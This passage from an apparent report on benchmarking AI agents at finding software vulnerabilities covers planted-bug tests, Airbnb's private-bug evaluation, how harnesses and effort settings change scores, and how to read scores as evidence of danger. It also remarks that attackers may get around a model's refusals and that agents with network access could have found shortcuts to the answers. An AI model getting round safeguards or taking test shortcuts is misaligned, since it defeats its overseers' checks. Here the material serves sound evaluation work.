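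SWE-Test also leaves out an important part of discovery, which is noticing that some code is wrong, because the agent already knows which branch to reach. Shi and colleagues mention a vulnerability in the video tool FFmpeg that an AI agent found after 16 years, in a line that fuzzers had executed more than five million times. The flaw was hard to recognise even though the line was easy to reach. A planted bug tests whether an agent can both reach the faulty code and recognise the flaw.

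Another limit is that AFL++ reached every target, so the tasks exclude code that fuzzers can't reach, where many zero-days probably remain. The agents also had network access and up to 24 hours per task, so they could in principle have run a fuzzer themselves or looked for public test files that take the branch.

Korda and Evron, who work for the security company Knostic, avoid benchmarks and judge their system by the previously unknown vulnerabilities it finds. They point out that the file names in the Juliet test suite reveal the type of flaw. Searching real software avoids such hints, but the total number of vulnerabilities is unknown, so one can't calculate what share the system found.

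Organisations can also test a model on vulnerabilities from their own software. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) used vulnerabilities that Airbnb, their employer, had found and fixed in its own code. Each flaw must have been present just before the fix and absent just after it, so the old version of the code can serve as a test. These bugs arose naturally, and because the code is private, a model is unlikely to have memorised it. Many are authorisation flaws, which let someone do something they shouldn't and are rare in CyberForge's corpus.

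Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 69% of 49 such vulnerabilities when it searched the code, and GPT-5.5 found 57% of 40 when it reviewed the changes that had introduced them. With so few bugs, the margins of error are about 13 and 15 percentage points. The researchers measured GPT-5.5's figure after improving its instructions, and they acknowledge that such tuning can overfit. Like any list of known bugs, this one is incomplete, because it leaves out everything that Airbnb's testers missed. Testers could fill part of that gap by planting bugs in code where nobody has found any.

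### What high and low scores mean for danger

People who assess whether a model is dangerous can make two opposite mistakes. They may raise a false alarm because a model found bugs that were easy, or feel falsely reassured because it failed a test that was too narrow or badly set up. How much a score reveals depends on whether the planted bugs are easier or harder to find than the zero-days an attacker would look for:

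| | Planted bugs are easier than zero-days | Planted bugs are at least as hard |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Weak evidence of danger | Strong evidence that the model can find zero-days |
| Low score | Evidence of limited ability, if the test was broad and the setup strong | Weak evidence of safety, since the model may still find easier zero-days |

Most of the evidence suggests that automatically planted bugs are easier for fuzzers to find than naturally occurring bugs in well-tested software, so a model's high score on planted bugs needs to be compared with a fuzzer's. An ordinary fuzzer found more than half of the planted bugs in the AIxCC final, so a model that did equally well wouldn't necessarily give attackers anything they don't already have. Assessors can run a fuzzer first and then report the model's score separately for the bugs the fuzzer missed.

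Assessors can also give the test to models whose record of finding real zero-days is known. If a new model finds about as many of the difficult planted bugs as Mythos Preview does, assessors should take seriously the possibility that it could also find zero-days in large numbers. If it scores no better than models that have never found a zero-day, there is less reason for concern. This comparison assumes that models rank similarly on planted and real bugs, and there is still little evidence for that. A high score also doesn't show that the model can turn a bug into a working attack, which has to be tested separately, for example with ExploitGym.

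A low score is reassuring only if the model had a fair chance. The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the model. In SWE-Test, Qwen3.7-Max reached 30.0% of the targets with feedback when it ran in Claude Code, 13.3% in its maker's software and none in a simpler program called Terminus 2. An assessor who used only Terminus 2 would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task. The effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons, also affected scores. GLM-5.1 reached 25.0% at low effort and 38.3% at high effort.

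Safeguards can lower a score as well. Anthropic designed Fable 5.1 to block some risky cyber requests. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and an attacker may find a way around the refusal or use a model without such safeguards. To measure what a model can do, assessors should therefore test a version that doesn't refuse.

The set of planted bugs may also be too narrow. A test that accepts only crashes can't measure how well a model finds logic bugs, in which a program breaks its own rules but keeps running. For example, a model could fail every test with planted memory errors and still be good at finding ways around a login check. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports on four ways to find logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best. The paper covers both past bugs and new zero-days.

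Even a broad test with a strong setup can't rule out danger if it has few bugs. A model that finds none of 60 planted bugs could still have a true detection rate as high as 5%, because a model with that rate would miss all 60 about one time in twenty. If it had the same rate on zero-days, it would find about 500 in software that contains 10,000. An attacker may need only one, so a model with a low detection rate can still be dangerous when someone can afford to run it on a great deal of software.
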